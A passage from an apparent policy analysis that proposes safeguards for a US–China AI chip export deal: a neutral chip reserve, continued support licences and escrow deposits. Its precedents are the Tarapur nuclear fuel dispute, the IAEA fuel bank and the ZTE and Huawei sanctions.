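Negotiators have more experience with nuclear fuel than with chips in protecting buyers from a supplier's change of policy. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and India promised to use only that fuel there. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a different reactor. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which barred nuclear exports to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do.

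Carter approved more fuel for Tarapur in 1980, and the Senate upheld the approval by 48 votes to 46. After that, the US supply stopped. In 1982 the Reagan administration and India agreed that France would provide the fuel instead, and China and Russia later supplied some too. India lost its US supply because Congress added a condition 15 years after the agreement, in response to something India had done elsewhere. India had not diverted fuel from Tarapur.

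China could not switch to another foreign supplier as India did. No other country sells AI chips comparable to Nvidia's, and US export rules cover many foreign chips made with American technology. Huawei's chips are the nearest substitute, so if the US cut off sales, China would have to rely on its own industry or on chips it had already obtained.

The United States and India addressed the Tarapur problem in their 2008 civil nuclear agreement. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve to guard against supply interruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies stopped anyway, the two governments would convene friendly supplier countries such as France, Russia and Britain to restore them.

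Members of Congress saw that a large fuel reserve would also protect India if it tested another nuclear weapon. A 2006 law called for limiting the reserve to the reactors' reasonable operating needs. The State Department told Congress that the American fuel assurances would not shield India from the consequences of a test, and President George W. Bush said they were political commitments, not legally binding ones. These interpretations caused an uproar when they became public in 2008, because the Indian government had presented the assurances as firm. The compute agreement should therefore include the chip reserve's exception for bad conduct, so that both sides have to accept it. The assurances to India have not faced a real test, because American companies have yet to build a reactor there under the nuclear agreement.

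The International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank in Kazakhstan has the exception in its rules. A country can buy fuel from the bank if a disruption has cut off its normal supply, it cannot obtain fuel elsewhere, and the agency has found no diversion of the country's nuclear material. The bank received its first delivery in 2019 and holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and a private American foundation, provided $150 million. No country appears to have used the bank, and it would help one reactor for a few years, so it is better evidence that governments can agree on rules for release than that a reserve changes anyone's behaviour.

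### A reserve of chips

Suppose the illustrative deal includes a reserve of 250,000 H200s, enough to replace a year's worn-out and outdated chips in a stock of 1 million. China pays for the chips and puts them into service only if the United States ends the relief without cause. Suppose also that the reserve halves China's one-off loss from a cut-off, K, from 20 to 10. Its effect on the American threat depends on who holds it. With a 10% yearly withdrawal risk, the model gives these results:

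| Arrangement | Value of the deal to China | China's loss if caught cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 10 | 30 |
| Reserve in China | 15 | 25 |
| Reserve held by a neutral body, released only after withdrawal without cause | 15 | 35 |
| The same, when 2 points of the risk are false alarms | 14 | 34 |

A reserve in China weakens the penalty because Beijing could use it after cheating. Beijing could also break the seals and add 250,000 chips to its computing power overnight, so the chips would have to count towards the ceiling even while idle. If the reserve were neutral, Beijing would forfeit it by cheating, which strengthens the penalty. In the ten-tranche schedule, the threat to stop deliveries no longer deterred cheating after the seventh tranche. With 250,000 more chips at stake, the threat would deter cheating until the last tranche had arrived.

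Chips lose value in storage faster than uranium, which keeps for decades. If an H200 is useful for four years, it loses a quarter of its value each year it sits in a warehouse. At the assumed price, the reserve would cost $6.25 billion to fill and lose about $1.6 billion a year. Rotating the stock would keep the reserve up to date, but Chinese companies would then receive 250,000 chips that were already a year old.

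American law is a harder problem, because a president who had just ended the relief could use export rules to forbid the chips' release. The relief statute would need to authorise release in advance, on a finding by the neutral body, and a later Congress could repeal that authorisation. The host government could release the chips anyway, but its companies might then face American penalties. A host that borders China, such as Kazakhstan, could at least deliver the chips without sending them through another country. Washington has accepted an international nuclear fuel bank outside its control, but that bank serves countries in general and holds nothing that could give a rival a military advantage.

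### Spare parts, deposits and computing power abroad

Losing spare parts or software updates could hurt sooner than losing new chips. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran. Within weeks ZTE said its main operations had stopped. The department added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019 but issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep supporting existing networks and phones. It extended the licence several times before letting it expire in August 2020.

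A compute agreement could include a similar licence that lasts for two years after any withdrawal without cause. The United States would give up little, because the licence would keep old chips running without adding new ones. The licence should end if inspectors confirm cheating, although software already installed in China would keep working.

The ZTE case is also a precedent for a deposit. To end the ban, the company paid a $1 billion fine and placed another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again during the next ten years. A compute agreement would need deposits from both governments. Congress would be unlikely to approve money that could go to China, but chip sales could fund the American deposit. Financial Express reports that H200s entering the United States on their way to China face a 25% tariff. At the assumed price, the tariff would raise about $3.1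 billion on 500,000 chips a year. A neutral bank could hold the money, return it to the Treasury if China cheated, and refund the Chinese buyers if the United States withdrew without cause.

That would give Washington a direct financial reason to keep its word, though $3.1 billion is a small sum for the federal government. Congress would have to authorise the arrangement, and critics of the 15% charge would again object that the government was selling exceptions to a security policy. The deposit would also be small at the start, when China would already have given inspectors its register but received few chips. The chip reserve China had paid for could serve as its own deposit.

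Chinese companies could also keep some of their computing power in countries such as Malaysia, either by renting it or by owning the data centres. Inspectors could visit these sites more easily, and the host could cut off access after a verified breach. Foreign capacity is therefore attractive to the United States, but it protects China poorly because Washington could cut off access with another rule like November's. An exemption in the relief statute would help until a later Congress removed it. After that, a data-centre operator in Malaysia would have to choose between its Chinese customers and its supply of American chips, much as European companies had to choose between Iran and the American market.
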